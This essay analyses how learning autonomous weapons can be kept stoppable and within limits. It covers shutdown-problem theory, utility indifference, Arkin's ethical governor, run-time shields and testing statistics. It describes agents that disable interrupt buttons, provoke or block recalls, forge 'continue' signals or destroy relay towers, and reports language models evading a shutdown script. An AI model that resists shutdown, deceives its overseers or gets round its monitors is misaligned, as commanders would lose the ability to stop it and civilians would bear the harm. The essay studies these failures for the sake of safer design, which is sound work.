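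They leave open whether the same can be done for methods that adjust a policy directly. This is a large gap, since engineers commonly use such methods to train robots and language models. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classes policy-gradient methods, which are one family of them, as not safely interruptible, along with Sarsa, though a simple change sometimes fixes the problem. It also describes a test in which a simulated agent has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. The agent can earn the highest reward by stepping on a button that disables the interruptions, but a safely interruptible agent should not do so.

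The proof for Q-learning depends on conditions that would rarely hold in war. The system has to be able to get from any situation to any other, which a drone can't do after it has crashed, and it has to try every action in every situation again and again. Interruptions could prevent this, so the proof also assumes that the system occasionally ignores the stop button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as it learns. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong use for an idealised learner, the probability after t steps is 1/log(t + 1), which is still about 7% after a million steps, though other schedules make it much smaller. Ignoring the button does no harm in a simulator, but no commander should accept it from an armed drone that is learning in flight.

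A safely interruptible weapon also learns nothing from being stopped. If officers had recalled it ten times on its way to a hospital, it would still set out for the hospital an eleventh time. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so a recall gives no information about what the system's goals should be. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a human pressing the switch is evidence that the action was wrong, and the robot should learn from it. A commander would want a weapon to learn that its target was wrong, but not how to avoid the next recall. Turning off learning while the weapon is in service, and letting engineers decide which recalls to use in retraining, would come closest to that.

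### Paying a system to be indifferent

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) proposes compensating the system for being stopped, so that it gains nothing by preventing the stop. The compensation can be neither too small nor too large. Suppose a completed mission is worth 10 points, a stopped one earns only the compensation, and the commander presses a stop button on half of all missions. By giving up 1 point, the weapon can either block the button or do something alarming that makes the commander certain to press it. It gains by blocking the button if the compensation is below 8 points, and by alarming the commander if it is above 12.

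| Points for stopping when told to | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 9 | 2 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If stopping earns too few points, the weapon does best by blocking the button, and if it earns too many, by frightening its commander into pressing it, which could be worse. With these numbers, the weapon leaves the button alone if stopping earns between 8 and 12 points. That range narrows as the weapon loses fewer points for interfering. If it lost almost none, stopping would have to earn almost exactly as much as carrying on to keep it from interfering.

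Because the value of carrying on changes during a mission, Soares and colleagues study a version that adjusts the compensation automatically. The system's score U is

- U_N, its score for the task, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f, if somebody does, where U_S rewards it for shutting down properly and f makes the expected total the same as if nobody had pressed the button

They prove that such a system shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't sacrifice any task performance to make a press more or less likely.

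"Corrigibility" also proves that the system won't give up anything to keep the button working. If a large drone releases smaller ones, and listening for recalls would use a little of their battery power, the large drone would leave out their receivers, however badly U_S rated a failure to stop. The compensation f makes up for any low rating from U_S, so the system loses nothing by damaging its own ability to shut down.

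A stranger fault is that, until someone presses the button, the system behaves as if nobody will. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But if the system builds a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The system then expects 10 from carrying on, and the correcting term f gives it the same 10 when the arm presses the button. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. A drone with this fault would have a reason to get itself recalled whenever a mission was going badly, perhaps by heading for a forbidden area.

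Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the second fault, but they found the first harder because it follows from the compensation itself. They concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution. A more basic difficulty for weapons is that the method needs a known formula for the value of carrying on. A policy trained by trial and error doesn't come with one, and the goal it has learned may differ from the reward used to train it.

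### Thornley's theorems

Thornley defines the *shutdown problem* as the task of designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers an outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press if it can, and one that prefers the opposite will try to cause a press. The theorem has six conditions, including that the agent plans at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

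The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such preferences. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts, much like a reconnaissance drone. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it can discover from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose also that its preferences are consistent and that, given any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Then if it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, at most 6 are ties, so in at least 30 the agent has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

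The third theorem is about patience. A useful fact-finder should prefer 101 facts in the second period to 50 in the first. Assume that it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after a period in which it finds nothing. It will then prefer

0 facts, then 101 facts, then shutdown

to

50 facts, then shutdown

and will give up 50 facts in the first period to put off the shutdown. More patient agents would give up more. Thornley infers that the time and energy it takes to interfere with a button won't reliably deter a patient agent.

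He considers training agents to dislike interfering with the button, but thinks nobody could be confident that the training had worked. An agent punished for blocking the button in training might learn to avoid only that method, much as the drone in Hamilton's story moved on to the tower. Or it might dislike all interference, but not enough to pass up an unusually valuable opportunity. He also suggests training agents that can't rank every pair of outcomes, so that they have no preference between stopping sooner and later. This was still work in progress when he wrote.

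*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes that these theorems point to real danger. One of Thorstad's examples is a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when its owner tells it to. An agent could similarly prefer to carry on until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. That seems right about what happens after the order, but Thornley's first theorem is about what an agent does before anyone presses the shutdown button. A dog that knows it will have to give up its find may run off before its owner notices. Thorstad also argues that an agent may have several goals, such as respect for people's wishes, so even if survival is useful for one goal, the agent may not pursue it overall. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to mathematical results about most possible value functions,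 which reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. The objection applies to weapons because engineers don't pick a weapon's objective at random.

Thorstad is mainly interested in catastrophes that would threaten humanity's future, and he complains that existing evidence doesn't involve any. This gap matters less to a commander, for whom one ignored recall could be a disaster. Thorstad reports that in tests by Schlatter and colleagues, some leading language models often evaded a shutdown script to finish a task. DeepMind researchers replied that clearer instructions eliminated this behavior in the three models they tried, so ambiguity explains at least some of the results.

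For most weapons, the theorems describe a risk in future designs. A munition that flies for twenty minutes has few ways to interfere with its controls and little to gain by waiting. The risk is more serious for a language-model agent that runs a campaign for weeks and can message its supervisors.

### When the order can't arrive

Even a weapon that accepts every stop order needs a safe way to stop. Soares and colleagues ask whether a system partway through constructing a building should drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or keep parts of itself running for days to take the building down. *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes a similar caveat, that a proposal to put stopping ahead of everything else works only if the surroundings can cope with the change to a safe state. An armed drone over a town can't simply switch off as a parked vehicle can,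 so its designers have to decide whether "stop" means hold fire, circle, fly home or land in an empty field.

A more ordinary obstacle is that the order may never arrive. An enemy who jams the radio link can block a recall order to even a perfectly obedient drone, and theorems about incentives don't solve this problem. Someone has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. It could return to base, circle until the link comes back, finish the attacks that an operator has already approved, or continue the whole mission. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost communications were not to select and attack targets that no operator had chosen.

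The best default for a drone that loses its link depends on how often the commander would have wanted to stop the attack, and on how bad an unwanted attack would be. Suppose the commander would have wanted to stop 2 of every 100 attacks on which the link fails. A drone that always turns back then gives up 98 wanted attacks to prevent 2 unwanted ones, which is worthwhile only if an unwanted attack is more than 49 times as bad as the loss of a wanted one. That could well be true of an attack in a town, but it probably isn't true of an attack on a warship in open sea. If jamming sends drones home, an enemy will jam more often, so a default that loses few missions in peacetime exercises could lose an army most of its missions in war.

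A commander can give a drone permission that expires unless it is renewed. If the commander sends a coded "continue" message every minute and the drone turns back when one fails to arrive, it flies on for at most about a minute after the commander decides to stop it. But if 10% of messages are lost at random, the chance that all 60 arrive during an hour's flight is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so almost every mission would end early. If the drone instead turns back only after three messages in a row are missing, about 5% of missions end early, but the drone may fly on for about three minutes after the commander decides to stop it. Jamming and hills tend to block many messages together, so real drones would turn back more often. Regular transmissions could also help an enemy find the commander.

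The default also affects a learning weapon's incentives. If silence means carry on, a weapon that earns points for attacks can score more by losing contact, by flying behind a hill or, as in Hamilton's story, by destroying a tower. If silence means stop, it can score more by protecting its radio link, but it might also do so by forging a "continue" message, so engineers would have to keep the codes out of its reach. This is a good argument for making silence mean stop wherever an attack can wait. That default doesn't suit a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship, because an enemy could disable the ship's defence by jamming the radio just before firing. But the gun's crew are on board and can stop it by cutting the power.

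## Fixed limits outside the learning component

Engineers can address many of these doubts without making the learned software trustworthy, by putting the weapon's limits in a separate component that learning can't change. The weapon can still learn how to fly, search and aim, but its trained policy only proposes actions. The separate component, called a *run-time monitor*, controls which of those actions reach the engines and guns.

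Let a = f(x, o; θ) be the action the policy proposes, and A(x, o) again the set of actions that order o allows in situation x. The monitor follows a simple rule:

- if a is in A(x, o), carry it out
- if it isn't, do something safe instead, such as holding fire

The weapon then stays within its orders however badly the training went. The policy may have learned the wrong goal or lost an old limit, but this protection doesn't require anyone to understand θ. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, complain that Sparrow overlooked the possibility of building the laws of war into the robot in this way. Their reply is strong, but it assumes the monitor can tell whether an action is in A(x, o). A clock is enough to check this for some orders, while others require something like the judgement of an experienced officer.

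### Top-down and bottom-up machine ethics

Researchers in *machine ethics* try to build ethical behaviour into machines. Lin and colleagues divide the field's methods into top-down approaches, bottom-up approaches and hybrids of the two. In a top-down approach, the designer writes rules and programs the machine to apply them to each case, while in a bottom-up approach the machine learns suitable behaviour from examples or feedback.

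A survey by Nallur (2020), *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes attempts of both kinds. One early medical program derived general rules from training cases, and its designers hoped that trained ethicists would accept the results. It might advise a nurse to try again to change the mind of a patient who had refused a life-saving antibiotic. The nurse could ignore the advice, and the designers never tested the program with real users.

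According to Nallur, designers who work top-down must decide beforehand which rules to include. Those rules may contradict each other, and the machine handles unforeseen situations badly. Designers who use reinforcement learning must instead express good behaviour as rewards, which is no easier than writing rules and is harder to check afterwards.

A weapon with a trained policy and a fixed monitor is a hybrid of bottom-up and top-down design, because it learns its skills while people set its limits. This division seems sensible, since nobody can write down how to recognise a tank, and people want to be able to read and debate a weapon's limits before it flies.

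### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design of this kind is the *ethical governor*, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed with money from the US Army. They named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within a safe speed. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a component that engineers could bolt on between a robot's control software and its weapons. It works in six steps:

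1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". If the weapon has not identified the target with enough certainty, the attack stops here.
3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
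4. It looks for an obligation, meaning a rule for this mission that requires an attack on this kind of target. If there is none, it blocks the attack.
5. It searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.
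6. It lets the attack go ahead, or it suppresses it and tells the operator which rule was responsible.

The fourth step makes the design stricter than a list of prohibitions because it blocks any attack that nobody has called for, even one that no rule forbids. A gap in the prohibitions therefore does less damage.

An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction.

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
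|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | The weapon holds fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon fires |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon holds fire |

One person can override the system to stop an attack at once, but overriding a prohibition takes coded messages from two people, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior. The system first shows which rules the attack would break, and the operator has to check off each one. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the power to override prohibitions, so that the system can err only by not firing. That seems right, at least for attacks that can wait.

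If engineers build the table literally, the same override signal will mean "hold" when the governor permits an attack and "fire" when it forbids one. Suppose an operator uses the signal to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor detects a hospital and withdraws its own permission. The operator's signal would now permit the attack. The requirement for a second person should prevent this, but a separate stop signal that always takes priority would be simpler and safer.

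Arkin's team also kept neural networks and similar methods out of the governor, because nobody can read what such methods have learned. One component may change the list of rules based on experience, but these changes never take effect during a mission, and the operator can inspect them before the next one.

They allow one kind of adjustment in flight. The robot keeps a score, which the designers call "guilt", though they stress that the robot feels nothing. The score rises when an attack does more damage than the robot predicted or when people criticise it. As it passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. In one simulated mission, an aircraft bombed an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Troops on the ground then found that the bomb had killed two noncombatants, and the aircraft observed that it had badly damaged a civilian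 building. The designers gave each death 1 point, the underestimate of casualties 50 and the underestimate of damage 25, and scaled the total by 0.75 for the importance of the mission. Leaving aside adjustments for the particular robot and operator, the score rises by

0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) ≈ 58

out of a maximum of 100, so a second attack like it would disarm the aircraft completely.

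The designers chose these numbers arbitrarily, but the principle is useful. During a mission, the score can only rise unless an operator intervenes, so experience can tighten the weapon's limits but never loosen them. This could work for a drone that hunts radars, but it would be unsafe for a gun that protects a ship, because one bad mistake might leave the ship defenceless.

### What the demonstrations showed

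The team tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, which they based loosely on a real event in 2006, a drone finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. Its control software is set to attack every enemy it identifies, so it proposes to bomb them. The governor has a rule that amounts to

target identified ∧ target near a cultural landmark ⇒ do not attack

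and the cemetery counts as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason.

In another simulated mission, an enemy convoy stops between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. No prohibition rules out every attack, so the governor searches for a place to drop the bomb without damaging the hospital or the flats. It finds one, though the people in the taxi might still die.

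These tests show that a program can apply some of the laws of war correctly once it has the relevant facts, but not that a weapon could obtain those facts. The simulator supplied the enemy fighters, the cemetery and the taxi, but a real drone would have to recognise them through smoke, at an angle, from a moving aircraft. Arkin and colleagues say that they assume accurate recognition of targets, and that in most situations the technology of the time couldn't achieve it. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" and doesn't claim that armed forces could use it in the field. He told the science writer Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

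The funeral scenario is also easier than it looks, because the governor detected only that the fighters were close to a place marked on a map, not that they were holding a funeral. If they had been burying their dead in an ordinary field, that rule would not have stopped the bomb.

### Limits during training

Engineers can also put limits into the training itself. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, each step of a mission brings a cost c as well as a reward r. The cost might be 1 whenever the weapon attacks something forbidden and 0 otherwise. The training program then looks for the θ that solves

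maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E means the average over many missions and d is the largest average cost that the designers will accept.

This improves on subtracting a fixed penalty because the designers don't have to guess how large the penalty should be. Many training programs adjust the penalty λ for each violation as they go, raising it while the average number of violations is above d and lowering it when the average falls below. A penalty of 50 was too small for the radar drone when six radars were left. A constrained program would keep raising the penalty until such violations became rare enough.

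But a limit on an average still allows individual violations. Suppose d is 0.01 forbidden attacks per mission. A policy satisfies this constraint if it makes one forbidden attack in every hundred missions, or if it makes none in 9,999 missions and a hundred in the next. Under either policy, an army that flies 2,000 missions should expect about 20 forbidden attacks.

Limiting the average does give some protection. Because costs can't be negative, the chance that a mission includes at least one forbidden attack is at most d, or 1% here. But the formula also favors policies that use up their allowance where disobedience earns the most reward. For the radar drone, that means ignoring hold orders when many radars are left, which may be when the commander most needs it to stop.

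Setting d to zero does not guarantee that the weapon will never violate a limit. A true average of zero would rule out every violation, but the training program can only estimate the average from a finite number of simulated missions, and the real war may differ from all of them. Constrained training is therefore better at producing a policy that seldom chooses actions that would break its limits than at enforcing those limits. Such a policy is still useful, because a weapon will be clumsy if a monitor has to block every second action.

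### Shields and the conditions for their guarantees

A run-time monitor can guarantee that every action obeys a rule, provided it intervenes early enough. A drone can't stop instantly, so the monitor has to intervene before the drone reaches a boundary, while a safe way out remains. Engineers call a monitor that does this systematically a *shield*. They use a model of how the weapon and its surroundings can behave to work out the set of situations from which some fallback action will always prevent the weapon from breaking the rule. The shield then allows only actions that keep the weapon inside that set.

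Take a drone that can hover and must not cross a line on the map. It flies at up to 40 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs

40² / (2 × 8) = 100 metres

to stop. If the monitor checks it every half second, the drone can cover another 20 metres between checks. The monitor therefore lets it fly on towards the line only if it is at least 120 metres away, and otherwise makes it brake. The proof that this works is short. If the drone has 120 metres left and flies on, it will still have at least 100 at the next check, which is enough to stop. So if it starts with room to stop, it always has room to stop, and it never crosses the line.

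The proof says nothing about the policy. The policy could be badly trained, or could even be learning in flight, and the result would still hold. This is what makes the approach so attractive for weapons whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. But the proof does depend on other things:

- The model must be right about what the drone and its surroundings can do.
- The drone must know its position and speed, or at least how far out its estimates could be.
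- It must start in a safe situation, and a safe fallback must exist.
- The monitor must run on time, and the policy must have no other route to the controls and no way to rewrite the monitor.

If any of these fails, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if a strong tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 5 metres per second squared, it needs 160 metres to stop and may overshoot the line by 60 metres, even though the monitor worked as designed. Engineers can allow for this by assuming the worst wind they think possible, but this keeps the drone further from the line on calm days.

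The idea is familiar in aviation. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over from the pilot and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system only needs to predict whether there is still room to recover, not what the pilot will do.

Arkin's chapter in UNODA (2017), a collection from the United Nations disarmament office, describes similar work on robots. A team at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested constraints that kept an unmanned undersea vehicle out of forbidden regions while it completed its search. British researchers used *model checking* to verify the choices an unmanned civilian aircraft makes when it runs low on fuel or meets an intruder. In model checking, a program examines every situation that can arise in a mathematical model. Nallur objects that this method relies on the designers having foreseen the setting in which the aircraft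 will operate, the same weakness as in the first condition above.

Some separate safety layers offer no such guarantee. Vanderelst and Winfield, researchers in Bristol, gave a small humanoid robot an extra layer of software that predicted the results of its planned actions every few seconds and interrupted plans that would break Asimov's laws. They tested it in experiments where the robot's goals conflicted with the laws. But the layer compared scores, deducting the most for harm to people and the least for harm to the robot. Nallur warns that a small coding error could completely reverse the robot's priorities. Even without an error, other scores can outweigh a deduction, so a monitor for a weapon should block prohibited actions whatever their score.

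### The clean log

A monitor's most serious weakness is that it depends on the output of the sensors and classifier. Suppose a monitor forbids attacks on civilian vehicles, but its classifier mislabels 2% of them as tanks. Over a month, 5,000 civilian vehicles and 50 real tanks pass through the weapon's area, and the classifier recognises 45 of the tanks.

| | Passed through | Labelled "tank" |
|---|---|---|
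| Civilian vehicles | 5,000 | 100 |
| Tanks | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 5,050 | 145 |

The monitor will permit an attack on any of the 145 vehicles labelled "tank", although 100 of them (69%) are civilian. If the weapon attacks them all, the monitor's log will record 145 attacks on tanks and none on civilian vehicles, so an inspector who read it would find full compliance. The monitor has perfectly enforced the rule "attack only what the classifier calls a tank", but nobody wanted a rule that permits attacks on mislabelled civilian vehicles.

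The 2% error rate would produce many false targets because civilian vehicles usually far outnumber tanks. A classifier with a tenth of that error rate would still label 10 civilian vehicles as tanks. If it recognised the same 45 tanks, 18% of the permitted targets would be civilian.

A second classifier can help if it makes different mistakes. If each mislabels 2% of civilian vehicles independently, and the monitor requires both to agree, only about 2 of the 5,000 remain open to attack. But if engineers trained both on similar pictures, the second might repeat half of the first one's mistakes, which would leave 50 vehicles open to attack. A radar or heat sensor would probably help more than another network using the same image.

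The problem gets worse if the classifier itself learns. Twelve wrong labels were enough to make the civilian lorry a permitted target, even though the firing threshold hadn't changed. A separate monitor using that threshold would still have depended on the learning component. To keep a limit fixed, engineers have to freeze everything it depends on, including the classifier. Even then, a change of season can push a 2% error rate much higher.

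Nobody can detect any of this from the log alone, because it contains the same mistaken labels that the monitor used. Somebody has to compare the log with other evidence, such as wreckage or reports from people nearby. Arkin's guilt score does this to some extent, since troops on the ground can report deaths that the robot's sensors missed. But the score only helps after the first wrongful attack, so testers need to examine the classifier, monitor and policy together before anyone launches the weapon.

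### Measurement and judgement

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, bases much of his criticism of Arkin on this weakness. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. He says it can't tell a baby from a wounded soldier. His claim that it can't draw inferences is unfair, because the prototype did apply logical rules to the facts it received. But his main point is correct, and Arkin largely concedes it.

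How much the point matters depends on the limit.

| Limit | What the monitor has to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition | How many times the weapon has fired | Very little |
| Time | The time | A faulty clock |
| Area | Where the weapon and its target are | Navigation errors |
| Type of target | What an object is | Wrong labels |
| Surrender | What people are trying to do | Signals that depend on context |
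| Proportionality | The expected civilian harm and the value of the attack | No agreed scale for comparing them |

The first three limits are numbers that instruments can measure, and engineers usually know roughly how large the measurement errors can be. These limits also reduce the damage when other limits fail. A weapon with four missiles can't attack all 145 vehicles labelled "tank". Sharkey's *Killing Made Easy* similarly notes that the BLU-108, an American munition that releases four heat-seeking warheads, can't distinguish buses from military vehicles but can only hit things within 820 feet. A mobile robot with equally poor recognition could keep searching until it ran out of fuel.

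Sharkey argues that a robot can't follow the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" without a precise definition of a civilian, which the laws of war don't supply. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants. But the same reasoning would rule out recognising tanks, and networks learn to do that without a precise definition of a tank. Recognition has also improved a great deal since Sharkey wrote that a robot's sensors could detect that something was a human but not much else.

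Sharkey's examples are more persuasive than the argument about definitions. He mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, and insurgents burying their dead. A camera might identify every object in these scenes correctly and still miss what the people are doing and why. Surrender poses the same problem. Arkin's published algorithm includes a line under which the robot asks friendly forces to take prisoners if a target has surrendered or is wounded. The program still needs a way to detect these conditions, and naming a variable "surrendered" doesn't enable it to recognise a white flag. Sharkey calls the habit of naming part of a program after what its author hopes it will do "wishful mnemonics", a phrase he borrows from the computer scientist Drew McDermott.

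Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm. He says the US military already has software for this, but that it might only reduce the deaths at a school from 200 children to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies attacking at all. The governor's fifth step solves the easy problem. For the hard one, it uses a table of how much damage is allowed for each level of target importance, which people have rated in advance. Nallur likewise concludes that no known governor could judge whether an attack is proportionate.

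Making this judgement before a mission is acceptable in principle, and officers often have to decide in advance how much harm a target is worth. But the rating may be out of date when the weapon arrives. A bridge that was vital at noon may be worthless by three o'clock because the enemy has already crossed it, but the governor would still allow the number of civilian deaths that somebody thought acceptable at noon.

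### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, and his main reply to critics is that they should compare robots with soldiers rather than with an ideal. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites a 2006 report from the US Army's Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq. About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought they owed noncombatants dignity and respect, and 17% of the troops would have treated every noncombatant as an insurgent.

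Arkin thinks robots could do better than soldiers for several reasons. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so when it is unsure about a target it can wait, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It doesn't get angry or want revenge. It may eventually have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from many places faster. Sharkey answers that a robot can't feel sympathy or remorse either, and that the money would be better spent on training and monitoring the troops.

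Arkin is right to judge robots against soldiers. If a robot killed fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same operation, its inability to feel sympathy would be a poor reason to send the soldiers instead. But his evidence shows only that soldiers often behave badly, and nobody has a comparable record of governed robots in battle. The survey also measures attitudes and mistreatment, whereas a robot's typical failure would be to kill someone it had misidentified, such as a farmer classified as a gunman.

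The governor is best at preventing violations when the machine has correctly identified the situation. It would stop the aircraft in Sparrow's example, which detected the surrender, but not one that failed to detect it. Waiting when unsure doesn't fully solve this problem, because classifiers sometimes assign high confidence to wrong answers.

Arkin's reply also leaves out a comparison with soldiers who are helped by the governor. Arkin and colleagues note that this software could warn a human operator who is controlling a robot directly, and require a second pull of the trigger if an attack seemed to break a rule. Soldiers with such warnings might do better than either soldiers or robots alone, so some of the governor's benefits are not arguments for autonomy.

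Arkin and Sharkey disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Arkin accepts that recognising targets and people who are out of the fight remains very difficult. He wants such robots used only in narrow situations alongside human troops, and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. In 2017 he thought battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away". Sharkey thinks the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints that reduce civilian casualties. They still disagree, mostly about whether to ban the weapons before anyone knows how good they can be.

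### Orders that a monitor can enforce

This design helps most with orders to hold fire. Engineers can route a hold order to the monitor as well as to the policy, and the monitor then switches off permission to fire. The radar drone would then be unable to shoot at the remaining radars, however highly it valued them. The order still has to arrive, and the monitor has to verify that it is genuine, but neither depends on what the policy has learned. The monitor can enforce limits on area, time and ammunition in the same way, as well as a rule that the weapon may not fire without a fresh code from its operator.

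A monitor is much less useful for orders to accomplish something. It can prevent a weapon from attacking the wrong bridge, but it can't make the weapon find the right one. It can help enforce an order to return by handing control to a simple, well-tested program that flies the weapon home, provided the weapon has enough fuel and can still navigate.

A monitor can enforce orders about types of target only as well as the classifier can recognise those types. A ban on attacking ships below a certain length might work well because length is measurable, but a ban on attacking civilians in a town would not. Present monitors mostly cannot enforce orders to respect surrender or avoid disproportionate harm. For the same reason, a governor could block an unlawful order only if the order broke a rule that the governor could check.

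A commander can partly make up for this by choosing where to use the weapon. If no civilians are present, a limit on area provides much of the protection that would depend on recognition elsewhere. This fits Sparrow's 2016 concession that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted. But someone has to judge that there are no civilians in the area, and notice if a fishing boat or a column of refugees enters it.

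Commanders could also word their orders so that a monitor can enforce them. For example, a monitor can use a map, a clock and a counter to enforce "Attack nothing outside this square, nothing after 16:00, and no more than two vehicles." This is far more reliable than enforcing "Attack tanks but spare civilian vehicles," which depends on the classifier, but the weapon could still attack two civilian vehicles within those limits.

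## Testing and legal review of weapons that learn

A monitor can keep a weapon inside a set area, but whether the weapon spares a lorry or recognises a surrender depends on what it has learned. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in the machine's performance. Once a weapon is out of radio contact, its commander has only indirect control. That trust has to come from evidence, most of it collected before the weapon is in use.

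### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers order a weapon to hold fire n times, and it obeys every time. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly

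p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures in 10,000 such orders at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

Testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a limit of 1 failure in 100,000. At 100 trials a day, that would take more than eight years. If the weapon fails once in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so testers need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support a limit of 0.1%. They would probably prefer to have the fault fixed, but the repaired weapon is a new version, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero.

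The trials also have to include enough hold orders. If only 30 of 3,000 test missions included one, a record without a failure supports an upper limit of only 10% on the failure rate for hold orders. Replaying the same scene in a simulator doesn't lower that limit, because a frozen policy that makes no random choices will respond identically each time. Replaying 50 scenes 60 times each produces 3,000 results but only 50 separate trials, which, without a failure, support a limit of about 6%.

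Testers can't try every situation a weapon might meet. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, passing traffic, enemy tricks and the behaviour of friendly forces, and estimates that these could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. It also suggests that fast simulators could test a weapon's software in trillions of scenarios. That would help a great deal, but a clean record in a simulator only shows that failures are rare in the simulator. If real smoke scatters light differently from simulated smoke, more simulated runs won't reveal the difference.

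The guidebook therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This is sensible, since no single method is sufficient. But an assurance case may not produce a failure rate, and the commander then has to rely on the judgement of whoever weighed the evidence.

Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, describe two methods that don't depend on counting trials, one of which is formal proof. (This is David Sparrow, not the philosopher Robert Sparrow.) Engineers can sometimes prove that software has a certain property, such as that a weapon can't fire while its turret is turning. But the techniques work only for fairly small systems, they can't prove many desirable properties, and any change to the software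 may invalidate the proof.

The other method is adversarial testing, in which testers look for ways to make the weapon fail, as an enemy would. Suppose a drone ignores a hold order only when a certain pattern of jamming arrives at the same moment, and this happens by chance on one mission in 100,000. Finding the fault through random trials would probably take years, but a tester who suspected jamming might find it in an afternoon. An enemy might find it just as quickly, and could then produce the pattern on every mission. An intelligent opponent can therefore raise the weapon's failure rate above the rate measured in random trials.

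### What learning does to the evidence

All this evidence is about a weapon with one set of parameters θ. If θ changes, the evidence describes an earlier version of the weapon. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues call comprehensive testing impractical for systems whose response to the same inputs can change over time. Their paper examines whether the Pentagon could license such systems based on evidence about them.

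The old results still have some value if the change was small. Testers can run a *regression test*, which repeats earlier tests to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Suppose engineers retrain a weapon every week, and one update in 50 causes it to ignore 1% of hold orders. A regression test with 300 hold orders would detect such an update with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

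Over 100 weeks, the engineers should expect two bad updates, with about a 10% chance that at least one gets through. But if a bad update causes the weapon to ignore 0.1% of hold orders, the same test detects it only 26% of the time. Regression tests are much better at finding large faults than small ones, which may be acceptable for a weapon that attacks radars in a desert but unacceptable for one that flies over a city.

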